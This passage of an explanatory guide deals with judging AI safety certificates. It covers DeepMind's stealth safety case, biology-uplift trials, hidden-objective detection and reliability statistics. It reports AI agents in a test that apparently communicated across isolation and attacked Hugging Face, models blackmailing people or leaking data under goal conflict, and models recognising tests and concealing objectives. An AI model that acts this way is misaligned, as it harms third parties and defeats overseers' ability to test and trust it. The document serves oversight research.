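| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
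| It lacks the stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the aware behaviour that the tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |

The narrow claims are better supported because they are about the tasks themselves. A model that fails a long stealth task may lack stealth, but it may also be bad at planning. In real use, it might have tools, stored notes and background information that the test didn't provide. A reader who sees only "the model failed the stealth tests" can easily infer the claim in the second row from the one in the first.

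These grades also involve judgement. The two team members who did the grading report that the exercise forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but that its results weren't directly useful. The objection to the first premise is more important, because it would remain even if all four rows had strong grades.

### Was the review fair to DeepMind?

The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe, which is a recognised way to counter the optimism of people who write safety cases. This approach also made a long list of faults likely. Bloomfield helped invent the method they used, and some of their complaints are about whether DeepMind followed the method's format, which matters less than whether the premises are true.

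DeepMind may never have intended the safety case to justify deploying the model. Its framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory, and Barrett and colleagues couldn't establish whether the safety case was research or part of the deployment decision. They judged it as if it supported deployment. If it was research, it would be unfair to fault DeepMind for leaving out a full record of hazards. But the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model to its users, cited the safety case, so a reader could reasonably have taken it as more than research.

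DeepMind also made the criticism possible by publishing its reasoning, releasing its tests for others to use and answering questions about the main claim. Its only other contact with the reviewers was a chance to comment on a draft, unlike in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not specific to DeepMind.

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. A company or a regulator could staff a review of that size. For some of the reviewers, it was their first work on a safety case. Many of the problems were visible on first reading, and the team says that with closer contact it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. The delay is harder to fix. The review appeared almost a year after the paper, but DeepMind intended its conclusion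 to cover immediate successors of the model for about four months.

### What an incident can show

A similar incident occurred at another company in July 2026, about three months after the reviewers described the badly sealed test environment. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills, and on 20 July it found that they had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

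METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored.

The breach refutes the assumption that a test is harmless because it takes place in isolation. Many threat models begin when customers get the system, and so leave out the period when developers are testing its most dangerous abilities. It also counts against two other assumptions:

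- **The developer will notice first.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.
- **Agents fail separately.** Hundreds of agents that could exchange messages joined the same attack, so an issuer can't treat their failures as independent.

The Hugging Face breach is good evidence that such an incident can happen, but nobody can work out a rate from it without knowing how many similar tests ended without incident and how many ended badly without anyone noticing. It also does not confirm the reviewers' whole path, which went on to severe harm. Still, an issuer who writes "we test in isolation" should now have to say who tried to disprove that claim.

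### Testing a path by experiment

Developers can sometimes test one step of a path to harm directly. AI companies worry that their models could help untrained people make biological weapons, partly because the models do well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a person who gets good answers must still do the laboratory work, and a threat model based only on test scores leaves out that step.

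In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a virus that doesn't cause disease. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

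| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

On these figures, participants with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

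The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With so few successes, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial therefore does not prove that AI doesn't help.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to copy from video than from text.

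A second experiment tested a different step and had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), biology novices worked on computer-based tasks, such as written questions and coding, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The two results are compatible, since AI may help a great deal with working out what to do and much less with doing it.

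Nor does a difficult last step cancel a gain at an earlier one. Suppose a novice has a 20 per cent chance of making a workable plan and a 5 per cent chance of then carrying it out. The overall chance is

$$0.20 \times 0.05 = 0.01$$

or 1 per cent. If AI raises the first figure to 80 per cent and leaves the second alone, the overall chance becomes 4 per cent. That is still low, but it is four times as high. These numbers are invented. A threat model needs real ones for both steps, measured on the same kind of person.

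The trial also left out parts of the path, which made the participants' job easier than a real attacker's. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. But the trial may understate the danger in other respects, because some participants made little use of the models and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as the worst case.

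The models also date from mid-2025, and developers have replaced them several times since. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. The co-author considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the money, and proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers use for each release. The proposal works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, and a company that lets anyone download its model can't take it back.

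A certificate could cite the trial as evidence that in mid-2025, novices with a laboratory and eight weeks rarely completed this work, with or without AI, but not as evidence about trained biologists. METR's author points out that the trial directly addressed only one threat model and that studies of expert teams will be much harder to run.

### Asking experts

Without experiments or incidents, an issuer has to rely on expert judgement. Experts can suggest paths that nobody has tried, say which steps are hardest and give rough probabilities. But their estimates can be badly wrong, and the novice trial gave a rare chance to measure how wrong.

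In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters to predict the results before they came out. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median prediction of success | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
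| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew most about the work but made the least accurate predictions, perhaps because people who have done something for years forget how hard it was to learn. The biosecurity experts' accuracy fell between that of the virologists and the professional forecasters. The groups were small, though, and the differences could be partly chance. One trial is not enough to conclude that certifiers should replace virologists with forecasters.

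Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter said 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high. An issuer that consults three or four experts could get almost any figure in that range, depending on which ones it chooses.

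Learning the results changed the forecasts only a little. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The answers also moved much closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the results, so they may have converged without becoming more accurate.

Experts overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, but Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Marking down every expert's estimate of danger would therefore be a mistake. A better remedy is for the issuer to ask the experts for some predictions that will soon prove right or wrong. It can then publish each expert's record beside their opinion. The issuer should also collect the estimates of danger separately, before anyone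 discusses them, and publish the whole range.

### Who checks developers' threat models

Developers rarely promise to let outsiders test their threat models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, including whether a third party validates the company's risk models.

| Score for outside validation of risk models | Companies |
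|---|---|
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, Meta, OpenAI |
| 10% | Microsoft |
| 0% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA |

On this scale, 50 per cent means that a framework covers the point moderately well but leaves important gaps. No company scored more than 10 per cent for committing to update its risk models with what its red teams find. So no company has firmly promised to add a new path to harm to its threat model, even if it discovers that path in its own tests.

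The raters work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, and one of them took part in the review of DeepMind's safety case. Their scores also depend on judgement, although they publish their reasons for each one. Anthropic has replaced its framework since the rating.

The scores measure written promises, which may differ from what a company does. DeepMind scored zero, yet it published an argument detailed enough for six outsiders to critique. A company with a higher score that keeps its threat model secret gives outsiders nothing to test. A buyer should therefore ask the issuer for a written description of the paths to harm, and for comments from anyone outside the company who has tried to refute them.

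## Deciding how much the test results support

The seller of the office agent reports 30,000 test tasks without a failure. A buyer who is satisfied with the threat model still has to decide how much those results support, which depends on the claim being made.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

A test can show that an AI system is able to do something. If the office agent sends a contract to a stranger even once, it is able to do so, however many later tests it passes. A test in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret. The agent may be unable to cause the harm, or the testers may not have found the request that triggers it.

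For an ordinary fault, a clean record still counts, because a faulty system would probably have failed at some point. It stops counting if the system behaves well only during tests. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has some property $H$. Bayes' rule gives the chance after the model passes a test:

$$P(H \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(\text{pass} \mid H)\,P(H) + P(\text{pass} \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

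If a model has a 10 per cent chance of having $H$, and models with $H$ pass a test half the time while models without it always pass, one pass cuts that chance to about 5 per cent. But if $H$ is a hidden objective, an aim that the model conceals whenever anyone tests it, models with $H$ always pass too, and the chance is still 10 per cent after a million passes.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) sorts claims by the evidence each one needs. Behavioural tests measure only what a model does, while internal evidence comes from the computations inside it.

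| Claim | Behavioural tests | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within stated limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model doesn't deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The table has no row for claims that a model lacks a capability, such as DeepMind's claim about stealth. Elsewhere, Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence for narrow limits on capability but not for catastrophic ones. DeepMind's reviewers likewise judged that its tests only weakly supported claims about real use.

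The office agent's failure rate is a claim that tests can support, provided that the agent treats a test task like a real one.

### Models that recognise a test

Some current models can sometimes tell a test from real use. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers distinguished test settings from deployment, and in which a conflict between goals led models to blackmail people or leak data. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 presumably also knew they were in a test, since METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

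This evidence doesn't establish how often models recognise a test, or that they behave better when they do. But recognition can spoil a test even if the model has no bad intentions. A simulated office often has invented company names, six tidy folders and an inbox with three emails. An agent that has learned to be careful when a task looks like an exam could pass 30,000 such tests and be less careful in a real office.

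Testers can remove some of the clues that a task is a test by replaying recorded tasks from a real office, and they can compare the agent's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary work. If the agent asks for confirmation before 30 per cent of outgoing emails in the tests but 5 per cent at work, the test results don't apply to the office. If the figures match, that is only mildly reassuring, since serious failures may be too rare to show up in either the tests or the logs.

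### Fragile assurance

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if it meets either of two conditions:

1. An independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions.
2. The structure of the evidence doesn't support the step from the evidence to the claim.

The office agent's certificate meets the first condition if the seller keeps its 30,000 tasks secret. It would meet the second if the seller cited those tasks as evidence that the agent has no hidden objective. A fragile claim can still be true and useful, but readers may treat it as better supported than it is, which creates false assurance.

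Seth and Sankarapu applied this idea to 21 laws, standards and voluntary codes. Thirteen jurisdictions have introduced 17 of them since 2019, and the other four are included for comparison. For each one, they compared the access to a model that the accepted evidence assumes with the access that outside evaluators can normally get. At the lowest level of access, evaluators can only use the model and watch what it does. Higher levels add documents, then a view of some internal computations, then the complete model and its training data.

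The study found no instrument for which outside evaluators could check every claim, and it coded most as partly checkable. Singapore's AI Verify was the most checkable because most of its criteria are measurable, such as robustness against specified inputs. The EU AI Act's articles on human oversight and conformity assessment were the least checkable, along with California's frontier AI law, SB-53, and the vetoed bill that preceded it.

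Seth and Sankarapu did the coding themselves and checked only four of the 21 rows against the official texts, relying on summaries and other secondary sources for the rest. Their discussion counts four instruments in the worst category, but their table shows three. They also assign the same access level to SB-53 and to the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models, yet rate SB-53 as worse. The difference seems to come from the claims they read into each law. They take SB-53 to require claims about hidden objectives, although by their own description it requires a transparency report on how the developer assessed catastrophic risks.

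They acknowledge that many regulators deliberately ask for a good process because nobody can prove the outcome. If so, the laws are less naive than the review implies. But someone who sees "complies with SB-53" on a seller's website still learns very little about what the model might be hiding.

### Evidence from inside the model

The remedy that Seth and Sankarapu propose is to add three kinds of internal evidence to the tests that outside evaluators already run:

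- **A linear probe** is a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model computes while it works and predicts, for example, whether the answer is deceptive.
- **Activation patching** replaces some of those numbers with ones from a different input. If the behaviour changes, that part of the model helps to cause it.
- **A before-and-after comparison** looks for the same internal pattern in the model before its safety training, to find out whether the training produced it.

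In one study, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If 30 of the office agent's 30,000 responses were deceptive, such a probe would catch about 29 of them but also flag about 300 honest responses, so only about one flag in eleven would be right. The researchers could also score the probes because they knew which responses were deceptive, and nobody can do that for a kind of deception that hasn't been recognised yet.

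In another study, several teams competed to find a hidden objective that researchers had put into a model. Teams with access to the data and tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team with neither, so the result doesn't show how much the tools alone helped.

Seth and Sankarapu want to try this in a voluntary pilot. An outside verifier would set minimum scores in advance, repeat the developer's analysis inside a sealed computing environment, and publish the verdict even if the analysis failed. They say that probes and small-scale patching are feasible for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of checks is not yet feasible for the largest models.

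They also admit that the science of model internals is "not yet mature enough to close that gap on its own". A probe can give correct answers without finding the mechanism that matters, and a developer could train a model to produce good probe results. If the pilot fails, they propose that governments ask developers for narrower claims. A buyer can already narrow the claims it relies on by disregarding "no hidden objectives" on a certificate, whichever kind of evidence the seller offers.

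### What 30,000 clean tasks show

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains that a program is either right or wrong for a given input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. If each input has the same chance $p$ of causing a failure, the chance of no failures in $n$ inputs is $(1-p)^n$.

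A high failure rate would make a long clean record very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95 per cent upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 30,000 tasks, the bound is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. This is exactly the rate on the office agent's certificate, so the seller ran the smallest test that could support the claim. Any failure would have raised the bound:

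| Failures in 30,000 tasks | 95% upper bound per 10,000 tasks | Tasks needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 63,000 |

The true failure rate could be far below the bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. The test would have given the same result if the rate were one in a million or zero. The rate could also be higher than the bound, since an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. A seller with such an agent who quietly repeats the whole test up to ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one clean run, so the buyer should ask how many runs there were.

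Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, express the same limit in a way that is easier to apply. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run without failure for a time $t_0$ should put the chance that it survives a further time $t$ at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 30,000 clean tasks, the chance that the next 30,000 will all be clean is one in two. A firm running 2,000 tasks a day would complete those in 15 working days. To be 95 per cent sure of a clean year of 500,000 tasks, it would first need 9.5 million clean tasks.

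### How low a failure rate testing can show

Aviation requires catastrophic failures of critical systems to occur less than once per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

By the 3/n rule, showing this rate by testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is around 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running continuously. Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for 114 years on average before the first failure. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that tests can put a bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for avionics. According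 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate these rates.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a military-style command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The engineers had found the common faults early, and the rare ones took increasingly long to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

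Language models may be worse in this respect, since Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to contain huge numbers of individually rare defects. Suppose an agent has 10,000 defects, each of which causes one failure in 100 million tasks. Together they cause one failure in 10,000 tasks. A test of 30,000 tasks would reveal about three defects, and fixing those three would reduce the failure rate by only 0.03 per cent.

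A developer's past success is weak evidence that its next model will be safe. If its last five models were all safe enough, and nothing else is known about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 7 chance (about 14 per cent) that the next one won't be.

One advantage of an office agent over an aircraft is that a developer can run millions of test tasks at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that fast, cheap computers have made very long tests feasible. They also deny that their argument implies a fixed limit for all systems. But they argue that as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment is reliable and whether the person or program judging the results can recognise a failure.

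If the judge detects only a share $d$ of the failures, the bound rises from $3/n$ to $3/(nd)$. A judge that detects half of them would double the office agent's bound to 2 in 10,000. If the judge is another language model with the same blind spot as the agent, $d$ could be close to zero for some failures, and even a million clean results would be almost no evidence that those failures are rare.

### What breaks the bound

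The 3/n rule also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, that each is a separate trial and that the system stays the same.

**Unrepresentative tasks.** Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result for one into a result for the other. Suppose 1,500 of the 30,000 test tasks imitated requests from new staff. If the system failed none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate for such requests is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. A firm where new staff make half the requests can't rule out an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times the certified figure.

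Suppose the testers wrote 300 different tasks and produced 100 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the agent handles all versions of a task in the same way, the 30,000 runs count as only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100. The buyer should ask how the testers produced the tasks as well as how many there were. Changing the wording more thoroughly can alter how the agent responds, though. *Bounding the Black Box* cites a finding that small changes of wording or format switch leading language models between refusing and accepting harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases.

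Dependence also makes calculations about backup systems unreliable. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks and a second model misses one mistake in 1,000, the rate of uncaught mistakes is one in a million only if the two models fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption. Programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. An ambiguous email that confuses the agent will probably confuse the model checking it too.

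If the seller tests version 2.1, finds two failures, retrains the agent and releases version 2.2, the earlier clean tasks don't count towards a bound for the new version. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that it hasn't except by running the repaired system for a long time. Retraining a language model can also change its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the repair.

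### Adding doubt about the threat model

A bound can survive all these checks and still be badly wrong, because the testers built the tasks from a threat model that may be false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to take such doubts into account. A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability if its argument is sound. The overall probability also has to include the case in which the argument is flawed:

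$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{sound})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{sound}) + P(\text{flawed})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{flawed})$$

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

For the office agent, the argument is sound only if the threat model is right. Suppose the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 if it is right and 5 per cent if it is wrong, perhaps because outsiders can give the agent instructions by email, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that it is wrong. The overall rate is

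$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.00509$$

or about 0.51 per cent, some 50 times the certified figure. (The 1 in 10,000 is an upper bound and may overstate the first term, but that term hardly matters.)

Almost all of the overall rate comes from the second term, and more tests of the same kind don't reduce that term. If the seller ran 3 million clean tasks instead of 30,000, the overall rate would fall from 0.51 to 0.50 per cent. Halving the doubt about the threat model would cut the rate to 0.26 per cent. A seller with money left for more assurance should therefore spend it on people who look for missing threats.

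The rate of 0.51 per cent is an average over ten certificates like this one, of which nine are right and one is badly wrong, so no single buyer should expect to see it. A firm that bought the agent with the wrong certificate would have about 100 failures a day. If the failures were obvious, it would switch the agent off within hours. But a leaked contract may go unnoticed for months, and some harms are so serious that one is too many. Ord and colleagues likewise reserve their method for high stakes. They argue that an extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

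The formula also works backwards. If a buyer can tolerate 2 failures in 10,000 tasks, the chance $q$ that the threat model is wrong must satisfy

$$(1-q) \times 0.0001 + q \times 0.05 < 0.0002$$

which means that $q$ must be below about 0.2 per cent. The issuer would have to be right about 499 threat models in 500.

### The objection that these inputs are guesses

The 5 per cent and 10 per cent figures are invented, and other choices give very different answers. The next table gives the overall rate per 10,000 tasks, assuming the certified rate of 1 in 10,000 holds when the threat model is right.

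| Failure rate if the threat model is wrong | 1% chance it is wrong | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 10.9 | 30.7 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 50.9 | 150.7 |

The results range from slightly above the certified rate to 150 times as high, so none of them should appear on a certificate as the true rate. The table can still show a buyer which disagreements matter. If an agent can do little harm even under an unforeseen threat, as in the top row, the buyer can tolerate moderate doubt about the threat model. In the bottom row, even a 1 per cent doubt makes the certified figure misleading. The buyer can then ask the seller which row applies and why.

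Anyone who uses the certified figure as the overall rate is guessing too, because they are in effect assuming that the threat model has no chance of being wrong, which is the least plausible guess available. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues more broadly that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, disputed and based on expert opinion, but that people have nothing better to work with and can't avoid choosing, since doing nothing is also a choice.

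Issuers have some evidence to help them choose the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top journals. They treat this as a lower limit for serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also suggest asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For the office agent, an issuer might be 99 per cent sure of what it knows about language models in general, 92 per cent sure that the threat model fits the office and 99 per cent sure of the statistics. Multiplying these gives about 90 per cent, so the chance of error is about 10 per cent.

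The statistics are the most reliable of the three, but they can still be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 per cent of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Given how often analysts overlook threats, a 92 per cent chance that the threat model is adequate looks generous. The figure is more defensible if "adequate" means that no missing threat would noticeably change the failure rate.

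Another objection is that a flawed threat model may overstate the danger, so doubt about the model should be able to lower the risk estimate as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general. But when the stated probability is already close to zero, the true probability can be much higher but only slightly lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that a particle collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If the argument behind that figure has even a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, that chance matters far more to the risk assessment than the figure itself.

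Any safety argument might be flawed, but Ord and colleagues say that adding a second, independent one reduces the doubt. For instance, the seller could block the agent from sending anything to addresses outside an approved list, which limits leaks by email whether or not the threat model is right. If the block also has a 10 per cent chance of being inadequate, and for unrelated reasons, there is a 1 per cent chance that both protections fail. The overall rate then drops from about 51 to about 6 per 10,000, which is still above the buyer's limit of 2 but is a much larger improvement than the seller could get from further testing.

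### A proposal for statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box*, by Levy and Perl, proposes a certificate that would put such arithmetic on an official footing. They complain that the major regulatory frameworks call for acceptable risk without giving it a number. Their procedure has two stages:

1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, $\delta$, and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand, $\varepsilon$. For a camera, the range might cover glare and scratches on the lens.
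2. The developer samples the system's behaviour within that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than $\delta$.

This two-stage approach has advantages. How much risk to accept is a political choice, like setting a speed limit, and the first stage makes somebody take responsibility for it before the results come in. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the second stage without seeing the system's internals, so a test could prove the claim false. A changed system has to go through the second stage again. These certificates cover random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, so one for the office agent wouldn't cover hostile email. The robustness certificates of randomised smoothing, by contrast, cover every change below a given size.

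The sampling tool, RoMA, takes an input that the system handles correctly and makes many randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, it records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. This lets it estimate failure rates far lower than the sample could show directly, but the estimate depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data. A failure rate of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the average, and a thousand samples will normally contain no scores near that.

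Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1 per cent of the exact answer on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. On a language model with random typing errors, it was off by less than 0.2 percentage points. Those are good results for ordinary failure rates, but an error of 0.2 percentage points is about two million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

Their worked example is a car's emergency braking system with a limit of one failure per billion hours. They describe the steps but report no measurements. They also propose to combine the scores for many pictures using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that makes no assumption about the shape of the data. For an error margin $t$ and a chance $\alpha$ of being wrong, it requires

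$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

pictures. With a margin of one in a billion and 99 per cent confidence, that comes to about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ pictures, or 73,000 years of testing at a million pictures a second. More efficient formulas exist, but they can't avoid the limits that Butler and Finelli described. The method is more believable for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

For language models, a problem arises earlier, because the scores under typing errors often don't follow a bell curve, and the formal guarantee fails when they don't. Levy and Perl suggest, as one solution, choosing a different or narrower range of disturbances for which the scores do follow one. They would require the certificate to list what it leaves out. Even so, this means choosing which disturbances to certify against by whether they suit the mathematics, when the choice should be based on the threat model.

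Levy and Perl's warning about a flawed metric applies here, since a badly chosen $\varepsilon$ may miss the real hazards. They also note that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The braking example also has a gap that they don't discuss. The procedure starts from pictures in which the camera has detected the pedestrian, and measures how often glare, scratches or noise make the camera miss that pedestrian. It therefore leaves out pedestrians whom the camera misses even on a clear day with a clean lens.

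## Checking who issued the certificate and what they could see

A buyer who accepts the statistics is still trusting whoever ran the tests and wrote the report. The issuer may have left out a failure, or may never have seen the records that would reveal one. Five questions help a buyer judge how likely that is:

1. Who chose the issuer, and who paid it? An issuer that needs the seller's business again next year has a reason to please the seller.
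2. What could it see? It might have had the whole system, the failed tests and the staff who ran them, or only a summary.
3. Could it publish its findings or refuse the certificate? A seller that can bury a bad report can keep hiring issuers until one passes the product.
4. What does it lose if it is wrong? It might lose a licence, a lawsuit, its reputation or nothing.
5. Did it judge the threat model, or only check that the seller had followed it?

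Suppose the office agent's seller chose and paid the issuer, showed it a summary of the 30,000 tasks and kept the right to veto publication. The issuer limited its liability by contract to its fee and checked only that the testers had worked from the threat model. There is good evidence that terms like these affect what auditors report. They don't prove that the certificate is wrong, because an honest issuer could accept them all and still do good work.

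### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from factories. In Gujarat, a state in western India, plants that could cause heavy pollution must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. In the control group, each plant went on choosing and paying its own auditor. For the other 233 plants, the researchers changed several things at once:

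- They assigned the auditors at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

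These figures show how little a clean report was worth. Of 100 typical plants, 59 break the limit and 41 comply. If all 7 reported violations are real, 52 violators get a clean report along with the 41 compliant plants. The chance that a plant with a clean report complies is then

$$\frac{41}{41 + 52} \approx 0.44$$

or 44 per cent. Someone who ignored the audit and knew only the average would have said 41 per cent.

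Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, about 10 violators would get a clean report instead of 52, and the chance that a plant with a clean report complied would rise to about 80 per cent. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

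Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people. That is encouraging for anyone designing an audit system, because they can change the rules more easily than they can change how honest auditors are.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, since the plants got them together. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement. The auditors also had an easier job than someone certifying an AI system, because they compared a measurement with a fixed limit and didn't have to judge whether Gujarat had set limits for the right pollutants. The trial is therefore strong evidence about whether auditors report what they find, but it doesn't show that better incentives make them look for threats that nobody has listed.

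### Credit ratings before 2008

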